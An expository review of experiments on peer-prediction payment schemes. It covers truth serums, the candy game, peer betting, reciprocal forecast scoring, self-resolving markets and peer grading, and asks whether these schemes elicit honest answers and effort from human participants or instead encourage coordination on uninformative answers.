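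Online participants may also doubt that promised bonuses will arrive. The interim payment was meant to address this doubt, but it made almost no difference, and the data favoured no effect over some effect by about ten to one. The test of trust was imperfect, though, because half of the group missed the first bonus by design. Martin Schnuerch, in a review published by Peer Community in Registered Reports, had warned that honest people who missed it might conclude that the algorithm didn't work. Any such loss of trust could have offset a gain among the winners. Participants also found the arrangement harder to follow. In the interim-payment group, 76 per cent correctly said that half would qualify for a bonus, compared with 96 per cent in the other truth-serum group.

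The complaint that the questions were too mild is stronger. Schoenegger, who also reviewed the plan, warned that some of the original statements dated from the 1990s and might no longer be sensitive. Neville and Williams replaced them with newer ones, but still aimed to avoid upsetting anyone. In the 2012 survey, the largest proportional increase was for falsifying data, which is far more serious than an opinion about bus seats. Neither registered report asked about misconduct, so neither directly contradicts that survey, but they undermine the case for routinely using the truth serum on opinions. No replication or meta-analysis from 2026 appears to change these conclusions.

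### When a shift can show honesty

Schnuerch says Neville and Williams's predictions rest on the "more-is-better assumption". This assumption is most reasonable for clearly defined misconduct, where people know what they did and have an obvious reason to deny it. It is weaker for opinions, because the respectable answer varies between groups, and it is no help with questions such as whether Charlie knows how to change a light bulb.

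Researchers can create a bias themselves so that they know its direction. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2022), in *Incentives in surveys*, asked people about their health and happiness and gave some of them a default answer, which tends to pull responses towards it. The truth serum reduced this pull on questions about happiness, because people put in more effort, but not on questions about health. It had no effect when there was no default. The reduced pull is better evidence of an improvement than a rise in admissions, though it shows that people answered more carefully rather than more frankly.

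A survey could test honesty in a similar way by mixing questions that tempt people to under-report with questions that tempt them to over-report. People tend to hide tax evasion and to exaggerate how often they vote or give to charity. A payment that makes them more honest should therefore raise reported tax evasion and lower reported voting and giving. If the payment instead made people more willing to say "yes", all of these would rise. If it made them more eager to look respectable, reported tax evasion would fall and reported voting and giving would rise.

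## Do participants coordinate on uninformative answers?

People who take a truth-serum survey have little chance to settle on a common answer, because they work alone and seldom know the payment formula. An experimenter who wants to test whether participants reliably choose honesty over a better-paid alternative has to show them the payments and let them see what others report. Gao, Mao and colleagues did this in *Trick or Treat*, where workers on Mechanical Turk played the candy game for money.

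### The candy game with real players

The workers read the Halloween story in an 11-page tutorial, which was mostly pictures. It included the facts that the theory assumes everyone knows, such as the share of M&Ms in each type of house. It also made clear that nobody else could see their sweet and that they were free to claim either kind. The workers then had three attempts to score at least 80 per cent on a quiz. Of those who tried it, 79 per cent passed, and the rest could not play.

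Players stayed in the same group of three or four for 20 or 30 rounds. In each round they received a sweet, made a claim, and then saw a summary of the others' claims. The payment table stayed on the screen, and players could not message each other. Everyone earned a dollar for taking part, plus their average payment per round, which could range from 10 cents to $1.50. Almost 2,000 people played, and the analysis covers 824 games.

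Gao and colleagues ran five versions one after another and used the results of the earlier ones to design the later ones.

1. The first used the two-player payments described earlier, under which a group earns the most if everyone always says "M&Ms".
2. The second paid $1.50 for any match and 10 cents otherwise, which is output agreement with a small consolation payment. Gao and colleagues hoped that players who could not talk would struggle to choose between two equally good blanket answers.
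3. The third compared each report with those of three other players. If all four gave the same answer, each earned 80 cents and could gain 10 cents by switching, so unanimity was not an equilibrium.
4. The fourth used the four-player payments described earlier, under which unanimity is still an equilibrium but pays much less than honesty.
5. The fifth paid a flat 90 cents per round. Each player played alone and saw nobody else's reports.

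### Working out strategies from reports

A player who holds M&Ms and says "M&Ms" may be honest or may say it every time. To tell the two apart, Gao and colleagues used a hidden Markov model, a statistical model in which an unseen state produces the observed behaviour. The state is the player's current strategy, defined by the probability of saying "M&Ms" when holding M&Ms and the probability of saying it when holding gummy bears. These probabilities are 1 and 0 for an honest player, and 1 and 1 for a player who always says "M&Ms".

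The model assumes that players start with one of a few strategies and sometimes switch between rounds. A computer searched for the strategies and switching rates that best explained the reports, without being given a list of likely strategies. In the first version, it found one strategy that was almost perfectly honest (0.99 and 0.04), one of nearly always reporting "M&Ms" (1.00 and 0.99), one of mostly reporting "gummy bears", and one of mixing answers. Gao and colleagues then estimated each player's strategy in each round, and counted a game as having reached an equilibrium when its players' strategies fitted one.

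The model leaves out how players react to their partners, so it can describe coordination but not explain it. The results do not depend on the model, though, since a simpler method classified the games almost identically. That method checked whether every player's reports fitted an equilibrium from some point until the end of the game.

### More pay for less information

| Version | Games that ended in a uniform equilibrium | Games that ended honest | Average pay per round | Average pay if everyone is honest |
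|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "M&Ms" pays most | About 46% on "M&Ms" | About 5% | $1.13 | $0.91 |
| 2. All matches pay the same | 36% on "gummy bears" | Under 4% | $1.05 | $0.98 |
| 3. Unanimity is not an equilibrium | None possible | None | $0.87 | $0.90 |
| 4. Unanimity pays little | Under 2% on "M&Ms" | None | $0.57 | $0.50 |

In the first version, only 8 per cent of games started with everyone saying "M&Ms". A third of the players said "M&Ms" throughout, and another third switched to it during the game. About 15 per cent reported honestly throughout. The organiser paid 24 per cent more than honest reports would have cost and learned much less.

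Players did not need to plan to collude for this to happen. Honesty is the best reply when the other players are honest, but it can stop being the best reply when some of them always give the same answer. Suppose a third of players always say "M&Ms" and the rest are honest. A player with gummy bears should then put the chance that another player says "M&Ms" at 56 per cent, and can expect 88 cents for saying it too, compared with 70 cents for the truth.

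In the second version, 32 per cent of players were honest at the beginning, twice as many as in the first. But many groups then drifted towards reporting "gummy bears". Gummy bears make up 55 per cent of the sweets, so honest players see slightly more reports of them, and in the exit survey players said this was why they chose that answer. The first two versions had the same number of players and rounds and differed only in the payments. The change in the favourite answer is therefore good evidence that players were responding to the money, although Gao and colleagues ran the versions at different times.

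The third version deterred players from always giving the same answer, but it did not make groups honest. Fewer than 5 per cent of games settled into three players always giving one answer and the fourth always giving the other. More than half of the players answered almost at random, saying "M&Ms" 54 per cent of the time when they held M&Ms and 42 per cent when they did not. They may have found the payments too complicated. Everyone tossing a coin is also an equilibrium in this version, and it pays 81 cents, not much less than honesty.

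In the fourth version, 26 per cent of players were always answering "M&Ms" by the end, even though they would earn only 15 cents each if their whole group did so. Groups that nearly agreed earned more. If three players say "M&Ms" and one says "gummy bears", the three earn $1.50 each and the fourth earns 10 cents, an average of $1.15. This may be why players earned more than an honest group would have.

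Two-thirds of players on flat pay were honest in all 20 rounds, although their answers did not affect their earnings. Some of the others almost always named the sweet they did not have. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm where honesty takes no more effort than strategic play.

### Objections to the experiment

Reporting the name of a sweet takes no work, as Lehmann, Kong and colleagues, and Gao and colleagues themselves all point out. This makes flat pay look better than it would in a real grading task, where a grader on a fixed fee can skip the reading. The lack of work does not weaken the evidence on coordination, because real graders should, if anything, be more tempted to give the same answer every time, which saves work as well as paying well.

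The flat-pay players also played alone, while players in the other versions saw their partners' reports, and some may have misreported because others did. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the drop in honesty came from the payments and how much from seeing partners' reports. This does not affect the change from "M&Ms" to "gummy bears" between the first two versions, since players in both had partners. A cleaner test would give flat pay to groups of three and show them one another's reports.

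Repetition also made coordination easier. Lehmann notes that players could learn to coordinate over many rounds, and that an organiser could prevent this. If strangers answered only once, probably fewer than 46 per cent of groups would settle on the same uninformative answer. But a third of the players in the first version said "M&Ms" from the start. Gao and colleagues chose repeated play because people who review products usually review more than one. For a future experiment, they suggested reshuffling the groups after every round.

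Reshuffling would not stop a large minority that agrees on an answer in advance. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) gives an example with 100 participants, each scored against one other person's report. Suppose 40 of them agree to always report "high" while the other 60 stay honest. The 40 can expect an average score of 0.68, compared with 0.63 if everyone is honest. The plan is most attractive before they look at the task, because those who then receive a "low" signal can expect only 0.48, compared with 0.52 if everyone is honest.

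Another objection is that the payment table made it easy to see that always answering "M&Ms" would pay well, because it showed $1.50 for two reports of "M&Ms". Participants who do not know the formula cannot spot such an opportunity. But if experimenters hide the formula, they have to assure participants that honesty pays. In this game that would have been misleading, since everyone could earn more by always saying "M&Ms".

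Kong and colleagues add that nobody encouraged the players to be honest, though a real organiser would. Weaver and Prelec's recognition tests suggest that encouragement would have helped, but most of their participants had no table showing a better-paid alternative. No version of the candy game combined visible payments with an appeal to honesty, so the experiment cannot show whether such an appeal would have worked. Miller and colleagues expected people to choose the honest equilibrium naturally because they have ethical preferences and limited means of communication. The experiment counts against this argument, since the players could not talk to one another and very few groups ended up honest.

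### Coordination without feedback

A later laboratory study shows that people can coordinate on a false answer even without seeing one another's choices. Camera, Garratt and Monnet (2024), in *Truth by Consensus*, showed 120 students a picture of one side of a coin and asked each to report heads or tails. The students could not communicate, and in each part of the experiment they made 16 reports before learning any results. Everyone in a group saw the same picture, so unlike participants in peer prediction, they had no private signals.

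In the first part, students earned $6 if they agreed with the majority of their group of 15 in every trial, and $1 otherwise. A group that always reported the wrong side would have earned as much as an honest one. But only 5 per cent of reports were false, and the majority was right every time. People can evidently coordinate on the truth when they can all see it and no other answer pays more.

In the second part, each student also had a label, heads or tails, and earned $6 if the majority report matched it and $1 otherwise. Everyone could see how many people had each label. In the third part, students could earn an extra dollar for agreeing with the majority.

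| | False reports | Trials in which the majority told the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Most labels matched the coin, no reward for agreement | 17% | 97–100% |
| Most labels matched the coin, $1 for agreement | 4% | 100% |
| Few or no labels matched the coin, no reward for agreement | 62% | 25% |
| Few or no labels matched the coin, $1 for agreement | 74% | 11% |

The extra dollar made students more likely to give the answer they already had reason to expect from the others. It reduced false reports when most people gained from the truth and increased them when most gained from a lie. Some of the change may have come from practice, because every group did the parts in the same order. Groups of 15 were about as truthful as groups of three.

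Camera and colleagues gave students a shared financial interest in a lie, which most graders do not have. But students could also guess from the labels what the others would say, and graders could do the same from other cues. If everyone in a course knows that most essays get a "good", graders can guess which answer will match without seeing one another's reports.

Psychologists have studied joint lying more directly with dice. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* describes an experiment by Weisel and Shalvi in which two players rolled dice in private and reported their numbers one after the other. If the numbers matched, each player could earn that number of euros, and if they differed, neither earned anything. Honest players would match one time in six. The reported numbers deviated from chance much more than when people played for themselves, although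 a later replication found a smaller effect. *Collaborative Settings Increase Dishonesty* (Du, Ma and colleagues, 2021) used a similar game with pairs who sat face to face.

*Collaborative dishonesty*, a meta-analysis by Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021), covers 87,771 decisions by 10,923 people. But the dice games differ from peer prediction because the second player hears the first report and can copy it. An organiser can prevent this copying by keeping reports secret until everyone has answered.

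The candy game may also have made lying feel harmless, since the only one misled was an imaginary clown. In the game used in *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026), two workers can misstate their expertise at the expense of a third player. A test of peer prediction could also include a third player who is harmed by lies, because a careless grade can hurt a real student.

### Making honesty the best-paid equilibrium

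Many players in the first candy game moved to the equilibrium that paid the most, so an obvious remedy is to make the honest equilibrium pay the most. Kong and colleagues call an equilibrium "focal" if it pays everyone strictly more than any other. Economists more often follow Thomas Schelling and use the word for a choice that people make because it stands out, like reporting the side of the coin that everyone can see. Even with a proof that honesty pays the most, experiments are needed to show that people will choose it for that reason.

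In their version of peer prediction for two-answer questions, they first choose a scoring rule that makes honesty pay more than any other equilibrium in which reports depend on signals. They then deduct a penalty from each player whenever all the *other* players give the same answer. Players cannot affect their own penalty, so their best replies do not change, but a group that always says "good" pays the penalty every time.

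Honest people sometimes agree by chance, so the method needs a fairly large group. In the candy game, the other three players in an honest group of four all hold the same sweet 45 per cent of the time. In a group of 30, the other 29 all do so in fewer than one in a thousand rounds. Kong and colleagues calculate that 30 participants are enough in one fairly unfavourable example, and note that no such rule can work with only two.

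The fourth version of the candy game seems to be the closest any experiment has come to testing whether making blanket answers less attractive leads to more honesty. Almost no group settled on a blanket answer, but no group became honest either.

However, this was a weak test of the proposal because honesty was not quite the best-paid equilibrium. The payment table has another equilibrium that pays 51 cents, a cent more than honesty. In it, children with M&Ms are honest and children with gummy bears say "M&Ms" about one time in twenty. If children with gummy bears misreport more often than that, "M&Ms" becomes the better answer for all of them, so a few mistakes or experiments by other players were enough to make lying profitable.

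Honest players had a stronger reason to stay honest in the third version than in the fourth. If the others told the truth, a lie cost about 17 cents on average in the third version, compared with only 2 cents for a child with gummy bears in the fourth. No group in the third version became honest, but honesty was not the best-paid equilibrium there either, since the three-against-one pattern pays an average of $1.35. The two versions show that removing the appeal of unanimous answers is not enough to produce honesty. Neither tests what people would do if honesty clearly paid the most.

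Participants would also have to notice that honesty pays more. Kong and colleagues give an example in which customers rate a restaurant under ordinary peer prediction. A satisfied customer expects a score of 0.530 for telling the truth and 0.524 for lying, and nobody could learn of so small a difference from twenty rounds of varying payments. Their adjusted rule is designed to widen the gap between honesty and other equilibria, but participants would still have to work out the gap themselves or trust what the organiser tells them about it.

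The first few rounds may matter most. *The Saga of KPR* (2017), a review of laboratory coordination games, reports that groups that start close to a high-paying equilibrium tend to stay there. Organisers might therefore benefit from combining a rule that favours honesty with clear encouragement at the start or practice rounds against honest partners. This is a guess, since no experiment appears to have tried either addition under peer prediction.

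Rules that use several tasks pay nothing for giving the same answer on every task, but participants can still coordinate on anything that distinguishes one task from another. Suppose half the houses in the candy game have red doors, and all the children say "M&Ms" at those houses and "gummy bears" at the rest. They always match at the house they share and match half the time across different houses, so they earn 0.5 points on average, four times as much as honest children.

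Shnayder, Parkes and colleagues present tasks in random order. This stops graders from agreeing to call every second essay "good", but they could still agree to grade essays by length. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) checks how much participants could gain by misreporting together, but it calculates the payments instead of observing people who receive them. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) analyses learning algorithms rather than people.

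Lehmann describes an experiment by Mandal and colleagues that based part of Mechanical Turk workers' pay on a version of correlated agreement. This rule compared the workers' forecasts with averages from an earlier forecasting tournament, so they had no partners to coordinate with. No published laboratory study appears to have tested whether groups can coordinate under a rule that uses several tasks, or under Kong and colleagues' adjusted rule.

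The candy game is more reassuring about swapped answers. In each of the first three versions, everyone naming the sweet they did not have was an equilibrium that paid at least about as well as honesty. But the hidden Markov model did not detect this strategy in any version with partners.

The players in the candy game had no chance to talk beforehand. If they had, they might have found a way to coordinate on uninformative answers. Students in the same course or reviewers in the same field can easily talk to each other before they answer.

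## Do the payments buy effort and better forecasts?

The candy game involved no work, so it could not show whether such payments make people try harder. A fair test needs a task where participants choose how much work to do and the experimenter can see their choice.

### Bets on how others will answer

The clearest test of this kind paid participants through a bet adapted from the Bayesian market, which the economist Aurélien Baillon proposed in 2017. The organiser sets the price of an asset whose value depends on the share of participants who buy it. If 60 per cent buy, the asset is worth 60 cents, so at a price of 35 cents each buyer gains 25 cents and each seller loses 25. Participants trade only with the organiser.

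Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025), in *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information*, apply the same idea to an ordinary yes-or-no question. The organiser announces the share of "yes" answers that everybody expects at the outset. Someone who answers "yes" earns the actual share minus the announced share, and someone who answers "no" earns the announced share minus the actual share.

In the candy game, the announced share of M&Ms would be 45 per cent. Suppose each percentage point is worth a cent. A child who finds M&Ms expects 59 per cent of honest children to report them, and so expects to gain 14 cents by telling the truth and to lose 14 by lying. A child who finds gummy bears expects only 34 per cent to report M&Ms, and so expects to gain 11 cents by telling the truth. A child who doesn't look still expects 45 per cent, so either answer earns nothing on average. Looking is therefore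 worth 12.5 cents on average, and the organiser can raise that by paying more per point.

But laziness can spread, because looking is worth less when other children don't look. If half the children answer without looking, and say "M&Ms" 45 per cent of the time, the actual share of "M&Ms" answers moves only half as far from 45 per cent as it would if everyone looked, and looking is worth only about 6 cents to the others.

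Participants answer only one question, and the rule doesn't favour the majority answer. Instead of a common prior, it needs the slightly weaker assumption that everyone accepts the announced share as the best starting guess. It also assumes that everyone is equally likely to have had a "yes" experience, so it suits fairly uniform groups. If all participants give the same answer, the organiser cancels the bets and nobody earns anything.

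### Counting zeros for a clue

In Baillon and colleagues' first study, 210 American students on Prolific saw ten pairs of boxes, each box holding 100 yellow and blue balls. They knew how many balls of each colour the pair contained and that the left box held more yellow balls than the right. A virtual coin toss had chosen one box in each pair as the "actual" box, and participants had to pick a box. Before picking, they could count the zeros in a grid of zeros and ones. If they counted correctly, they saw one ball drawn from the actual box, but they earned nothing for the counting itself.

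One group received a flat £3.25. A second gained 20p for each correct box and lost 20p for each wrong one. The third placed peer bets. If the pair held 120 yellow and 80 blue balls, the screen showed 60 under the left-hand box and 40 under the right-hand box. If 82 per cent of the other participants then picked the left-hand box, a participant who chose it gained 22p, the difference between 82 and 60, and one who chose the right-hand box lost 22p.

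| | Flat pay | Peer betting | Pay for the correct box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 68 | 70 | 72 |
| Tasks in which they did the counting | 72% | 88% | 94% |
| Average total pay | £3.25 | £3.34 | £3.50 |

Peer betting raised effort by 16 percentage points, with a margin of error from 5 to 27. This was about two-thirds of the gain from paying for the correct box, which requires the organiser to know the answer. The 7-point gap between the two was statistically significant only after adjusting for participants' characteristics and the order of the tasks.

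This is better evidence for a payment formula than most truth-serum experiments provide, because participants saw how the payment worked and nobody told them that honesty paid best. They did read that the ball's colour would help them guess other people's draws, which gave them a reason to think counting might be worthwhile. Most also understood the payment. In the peer-betting group, 81 per cent answered a question about it correctly before the tasks and 94 per cent afterwards.

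The sums were tiny. Seeing one ball raised the chance of picking the correct box from 50 per cent to only about 60 per cent on average. A look was worth about 4p per task to someone paid for the correct box, and about 2p to someone placing peer bets, even if everyone else looked and answered honestly. Participants didn't know the exact mixtures and could reasonably have hoped for more. But they may have worked harder because their choices affected their pay, whatever the formula. A group whose pay depended on its choices in some other way would have helped to test this.

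The flat-pay group also did most of the counting, although they earned nothing extra for it. Counting zeros takes seconds, so this is weak evidence of how graders would behave if they could skip twenty minutes of reading. Both flat pay and a bonus of a few pence might work much worse in that case.

The study is better evidence about effort than about honesty, since nobody had a reason to lie. In all three groups, participants who had seen a ball usually picked the box that its colour favoured. Under the payment rule described in the instructions, the peer-betting group would have earned up to 70p each per task if everyone had always picked the box with the lower number on the screen, but they did not coordinate in this way. These participants learned nothing about other people's choices until the end, so they could not gradually settle on a pattern as the candy players did.

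### Admitting to breaches of pandemic guidance

Their second study used peer betting in a real survey. In October and November 2020, students living in Britain marked eight statements true or false, such as that they had stood less than two metres from someone in a queue in the past seven days. Each statement described something official COVID-19 guidance advised against. A survey of 50 people supplied the first announced rates, and 642 others took part over the next two weeks.

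The peer-betting group started with a £1 bonus. They gained a penny for every percentage point by which their answer had become more popular since the previous week, and lost a penny for every point by which it had become less popular. Two other groups received flat pay, and one of these also saw the previous week's rates. Half of the participants answered about doing each thing "at least once" and half about "at least twice". The table shows how often participants answered "true".

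| | Flat pay | Flat pay, with last week's rates | Peer betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least once, first week | 32% | 37% | 43% |
| At least once, second week | 33% | 33% | 41% |
| At least twice, first week | 20% | 25% | 22% |
| At least twice, second week | 26% | 29% | 29% |

With the "at least once" wording, peer betting raised admissions by 8 to 11 percentage points. Showing last week's rates alone had no significant effect, so seeing them doesn't explain the increase. With "at least twice", peer betting made no significant difference. Baillon and colleagues suggest that the bet no longer outweighed the embarrassment because people find a repeated breach harder to excuse. That is plausible, but they focused their analysis on the "at least once" surveys because only those appeared to show an effect.

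As with the truth-serum surveys, nobody can check the extra admissions, and here the bet pays for predicting a trend. Someone who thought shops had become busier could answer "true" without recalling visiting one. The worked example in the instructions also showed a participant answering "true" and explained why such answers might become more common. The flat-pay groups never saw that example. The lack of an effect for "at least twice" counts against this explanation, unless embarrassment cancelled the effect out.

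This time, participants did get a hint about honesty when they read that remembering their own experiences more accurately could improve their bonus. That wasn't reliably true. In the second week, the "at least once" group started with £1.75 and ended with an average of £1.66, so on average they lost money on the bets.

The peer-betting groups showed little sign of extra effort. In the first week, the flat-pay group took about six seconds per statement, and the peer-betting group took almost three seconds longer. In the second week, the peer-betting group took no longer than the flat-pay participants who had seen last week's rates. Across both weeks, 67 per cent of participants in the peer-betting groups rated the instructions as very clear, compared with 92 per cent of the others.

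According to Lehmann, a separate study by Baillon, Tereick and Wang found that a Bayesian market had no effect on truthful reporting compared with no incentive. Because the two designs are so similar, he thinks more research is needed to explain the different results. For now, the evidence for peer betting comes mainly from an experiment in which participants counted zeros for ten rounds.

### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

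Yes-or-no bets don't suit questions that ask for a number, such as how many people a pandemic will kill in the next century. For such questions, researchers have proposed *proxy scoring*, which scores each forecast by its distance from a combination of other people's forecasts, such as their average. The idea is that a combined forecast is usually more accurate than a typical individual one, so it can stand in for the truth. *Reciprocal scoring* is a version in which forecasters work in separate groups and earn more when their forecasts are closer to the other group's median.

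*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) models why this should produce effort. Each forecaster cares somewhat about being right (weight α) and earns a prize for being close to the average forecast (weight π). Effort e produces an unbiased estimate of the truth with variance 1/e. The best forecast is that estimate, and the expected loss is (α + π)/e plus a term for the effort itself. A larger prize increases the loss from a given error, so forecasters work harder.

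This argument relies on forecasters sharing no information at the start. Suppose everyone knows that 20 degrees is normal for a given day, and each also has an equally reliable private estimate. Someone whose private estimate is 26 should forecast 23. But that person should expect the others, who also allow for the normal temperature, to forecast only 21.5 on average. If forecasters are paid only for agreement, 21.5 is the better report. Once everyone reasons this way, forecasts move even closer to 20, until everyone reports 20 and the private estimates are lost. Caring about the truth reduces this distortion but doesn't remove it. If all forecasters gave truth and agreement equal weight, this one would report 22.

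The problem disappears if the other group is honest and knows everything the forecaster knows, because the forecaster's best guess of the outcome is then also the best guess of what the group will say. It returns when a forecaster knows something the others don't, such as the content of an untranslated article. Karger and colleagues would therefore use large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5 per cent. That chance is much higher for truly private knowledge.

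Laziness can also be an equilibrium. If everyone expects the others to copy the first figure they find online, copying it pays best. Karger and colleagues show that one forecaster whom everyone knows to be conscientious can rule this out, as long as everyone who does the work expects to reach the same answer.

### A trial with ten questions

Their first study tested the idea on questions whose answers were known within a month. In early June 2021, participants on Prolific forecast ten figures for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures, share prices and the price of oil. For each, they gave a central estimate and four other points to show how uncertain they were. After exclusions, 1,284 people remained.

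Every participant earned $5, and five people in each group won a further $100. In one group, the winners were those whose forecasts were closest to the actual outcomes, measured by squared error (the Brier score). In the reciprocal group, they were those whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of "superforecasters", people with proven records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In the third group, the winners were drawn at random, and participants knew that nobody would score their forecasts.

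| | No scoring | Reciprocal scoring | Scoring against outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 433 | 428 | 423 |
| Median error, central estimates | −0.34 | −0.52 | −0.53 |
| Median error, all five points | −0.32 | −0.51 | −0.61 |
| Median time on the survey | 37 minutes | 44 minutes | 41 minutes |
| Average number of sources per question | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

Errors are in standard deviations of the unscored group's errors, and lower is better. On central estimates, reciprocal scoring did almost exactly as well as scoring against outcomes, and both clearly beat no scoring. On the fuller measure, scoring against outcomes did better than reciprocal scoring (p = 0.03). Reciprocal scoring therefore seems to be a close substitute for scoring against outcomes in this trial, though probably a slightly weaker one.

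These are some of the most persuasive results for any peer-based payment, because the sample was large, the experimenters assigned people to groups at random, and the correct answers eventually became known. The prizes were also small: five prizes of $100 among more than 400 people, or a little over a dollar per person. People in the reciprocal group spent about seven minutes longer than those in the unscored group but consulted hardly any more sources.

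However, the participants were predicting the forecasts of proven forecasters, not one another's. Lehmann points out that they may have treated the panel's forecasts as close to the truth, which would make the task almost the same as ordinary forecasting. The superforecasters were competing for accuracy against real outcomes, and they were much more accurate than every other group on central estimates (−0.87). They also had no reason to match the participants' forecasts, so the two groups could not coordinate on an answer that took little effort. The trial shows that a good reference panel can replace the outcome as a target. It doesn't show what happens when ordinary participants score one another, or where an organiser would find such a panel if nobody could check its forecasts.

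Lehmann describes two other tests of scoring against a group. In a 2025 study of unlikely events, Atanasov and colleagues found that proxy scoring improved accuracy over no incentive by about as much as ordinary squared-error scoring did. This matters because ordinary scoring takes many questions about unlikely events to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one. In an earlier study, 167 people forecast Australian box-office takings and were paid for forecasts close to the median. They did better than random guessing, but the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the payment helped.

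### Forecasts that nobody could settle

Karger and colleagues then used reciprocal scoring on a problem it was designed for. In summer 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 with and without each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. Nobody can observe what would have happened under the policies that the government didn't adopt, so each forecaster's bonus depended on how close their estimates were to the other team's median.

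The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. But the payment rewarded agreement, so agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. The forecasts that could be checked against actual deaths were too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was just under 379,000. The forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. The estimates of each policy's effect could still be sound, because they depend on the difference between two forecasts. Later research supported some of the rankings, such as the low value of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave less support to the policy the forecasters rated highest, a three-week stay-at-home order.

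In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of the 19 forecasters who completed it said they had sometimes reported something other than their true beliefs, by an average of about 15 per cent. The forecasters had been chosen for their skill and seriousness, so a less committed group might well have misreported more.

Researchers have also tried the Bayesian truth serum on long-range forecasts. Lehmann describes a 2019 study by Zhou and colleagues in which experts chose among seven ranges for future changes in energy prices. Experts who expected the price of oil in Australia to rise by 11 to 25 per cent would have scored well, as would those who expected a rise of more than 50 per cent, but those who expected a rise in between would have scored negatively. These scores cannot reflect accuracy, and an expert who saw them would have good reason to stop trusting the payment.

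Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose reciprocal scoring for forecasts of threats to humanity's survival, where feedback on accuracy comes slowly if at all. They would use it alongside ordinary scoring, and to judge questions and explanations as well as forecasts. A panel could include people with excellent records on questions that resolve within a year or two. We don't know whether their skill carries over to rare disasters decades away, and the trial with ten questions didn't test this, because its answers arrived in under four weeks. If the whole panel shares a mistaken starting view, its members will be rewarded for keeping it.

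### Markets that settle on their own price

In an ordinary prediction market, traders buy and sell an asset that pays out if an event happens. A *self-resolving market* pays out according to its own closing price, so it can cover events that nobody will ever observe. The danger is that no observed outcome ties the price to the truth. If someone pushes the price away from the truth, traders in an ordinary market can profit by pushing it back, but traders in a self-resolving market profit only if the price recovers before the market closes. A 2023 design by Srinivasan and colleagues gives the market a fixed chance of ending after each trade, so nobody knows which price will count. They proved that honesty is approximately an equilibrium, meaning that a trader can gain little by lying, again provided that everyone else is honest.

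Ahlstrom-Vij (2020), in *Self-resolving Information Markets*, is more optimistic about how people behave. Traders have to coordinate on something, and the question itself is the most obvious thing they share, so they may take it at face value and bet as they would in an ordinary market. In an online experiment, self-resolving and ordinary markets were about equally accurate.

Lehmann gives reasons for caution. Participants estimated the share of black balls in an urn from their own draws and the market price, using play money, with a small bonus for the most successful trader. A "shockingly low" proportion passed the comprehension check. If participants didn't notice that the market's own price would determine the payouts, they had no reason to trade differently, and the result doesn't show how people who do notice would trade. Professional traders or anyone with an interest in the forecast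 would probably notice.

A smaller experiment by Slamka and colleagues in 2012 tested three kinds of self-resolving market on 78 participants. All three did slightly worse than an ordinary market, and none beat chance on yes-or-no questions.

Ordinary markets may not be the right standard anyway. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, asked traders to estimate the probability of a geopolitical event before each trade. When the researchers combined these estimates using established statistical methods, the results were at least as accurate as the market prices. The traders were about to place a bet, which gave them a reason to think carefully, so this doesn't show that unpaid strangers would do as well. But an organiser who already has informed and motivated forecasters might gain more from combining their answers well than from a cleverer payment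 scheme.

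## Peer grading and peer review

Students who grade one another's homework do the same task as the essay graders, but they do it week after week with the same classmates, and a teacher can grade some of the work too. Researchers can therefore see how grading changes with experience, and compare paying for agreement with flat pay and with a few checks by the teacher.

### A class that drifted to full marks

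*Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading* (de Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos, 2015) describes an American university class that used CrowdGrader, an online peer-grading tool. The class had 83 students and 27 homework assignments, and each student graded five classmates' work per assignment. Part of a student's mark depended on how close the grades they gave were to the consensus.

The first assignments were easy, and much of the work deserved full marks. As the course went on, many students began giving full marks to everything. Careful graders then lost marks for disagreeing with these students. By the thirteenth assignment, 60 per cent of students were giving full marks to all the work they graded, including work with obvious flaws. The instructor announced a new procedure that would penalise this, and the share dropped sharply at the next assignment. But the procedure didn't work,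 and students soon went back to inflating grades.

This is the same outcome as in the candy game, but in a real course, where agreeing also saved work. The evidence comes from only one class with no comparison group, but it shows how an announcement can change behaviour briefly and then lose its effect when the marks don't match it.

### A classroom trial of the peer truth serum

*Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum* (Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca, 2016) tested a rule that should discourage such drift, because it rewards a match less when the answer is common. After each of three quizzes, students in an artificial intelligence course at EPFL in Switzerland could earn bonus points by grading classmates' answers with the correct solutions in front of them. For one part of the quiz, the graders chose which of three or four descriptions fitted a piece of code. For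 the other, they recorded whether a classmate had found and corrected each of four or five mistakes. Teaching assistants also graded everything, and the researchers used their grades to judge the students' accuracy.

The researchers split the students into three groups, which took turns with three payments: a flat bonus for taking part, output agreement, and the peer truth serum. Each time, a tutorial explained the payment and included a test question. Students paid by the serum had to work out what a report of "correct" would earn if everyone else also reported "correct". By the formula, the answer was half what output agreement would pay for the same match, so the question showed students that unanimous answers paid poorly.

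Grading accuracy did not differ significantly between the payments after the first two quizzes, for which each student graded four partial solutions. The researchers then raised the number to ten for the third quiz.

| Payment for grading the third quiz | Students | Wrong grades |
|---|---|---|
| Peer truth serum | 16 | 6.9% |
| Output agreement | 16 | 10.5% |
| Flat bonus | 14 | 12.0% |

Each student made roughly 25 to 30 judgements, so the serum group made one or two fewer mistakes per person than the flat-bonus group. Output agreement was not significantly better than the flat bonus.

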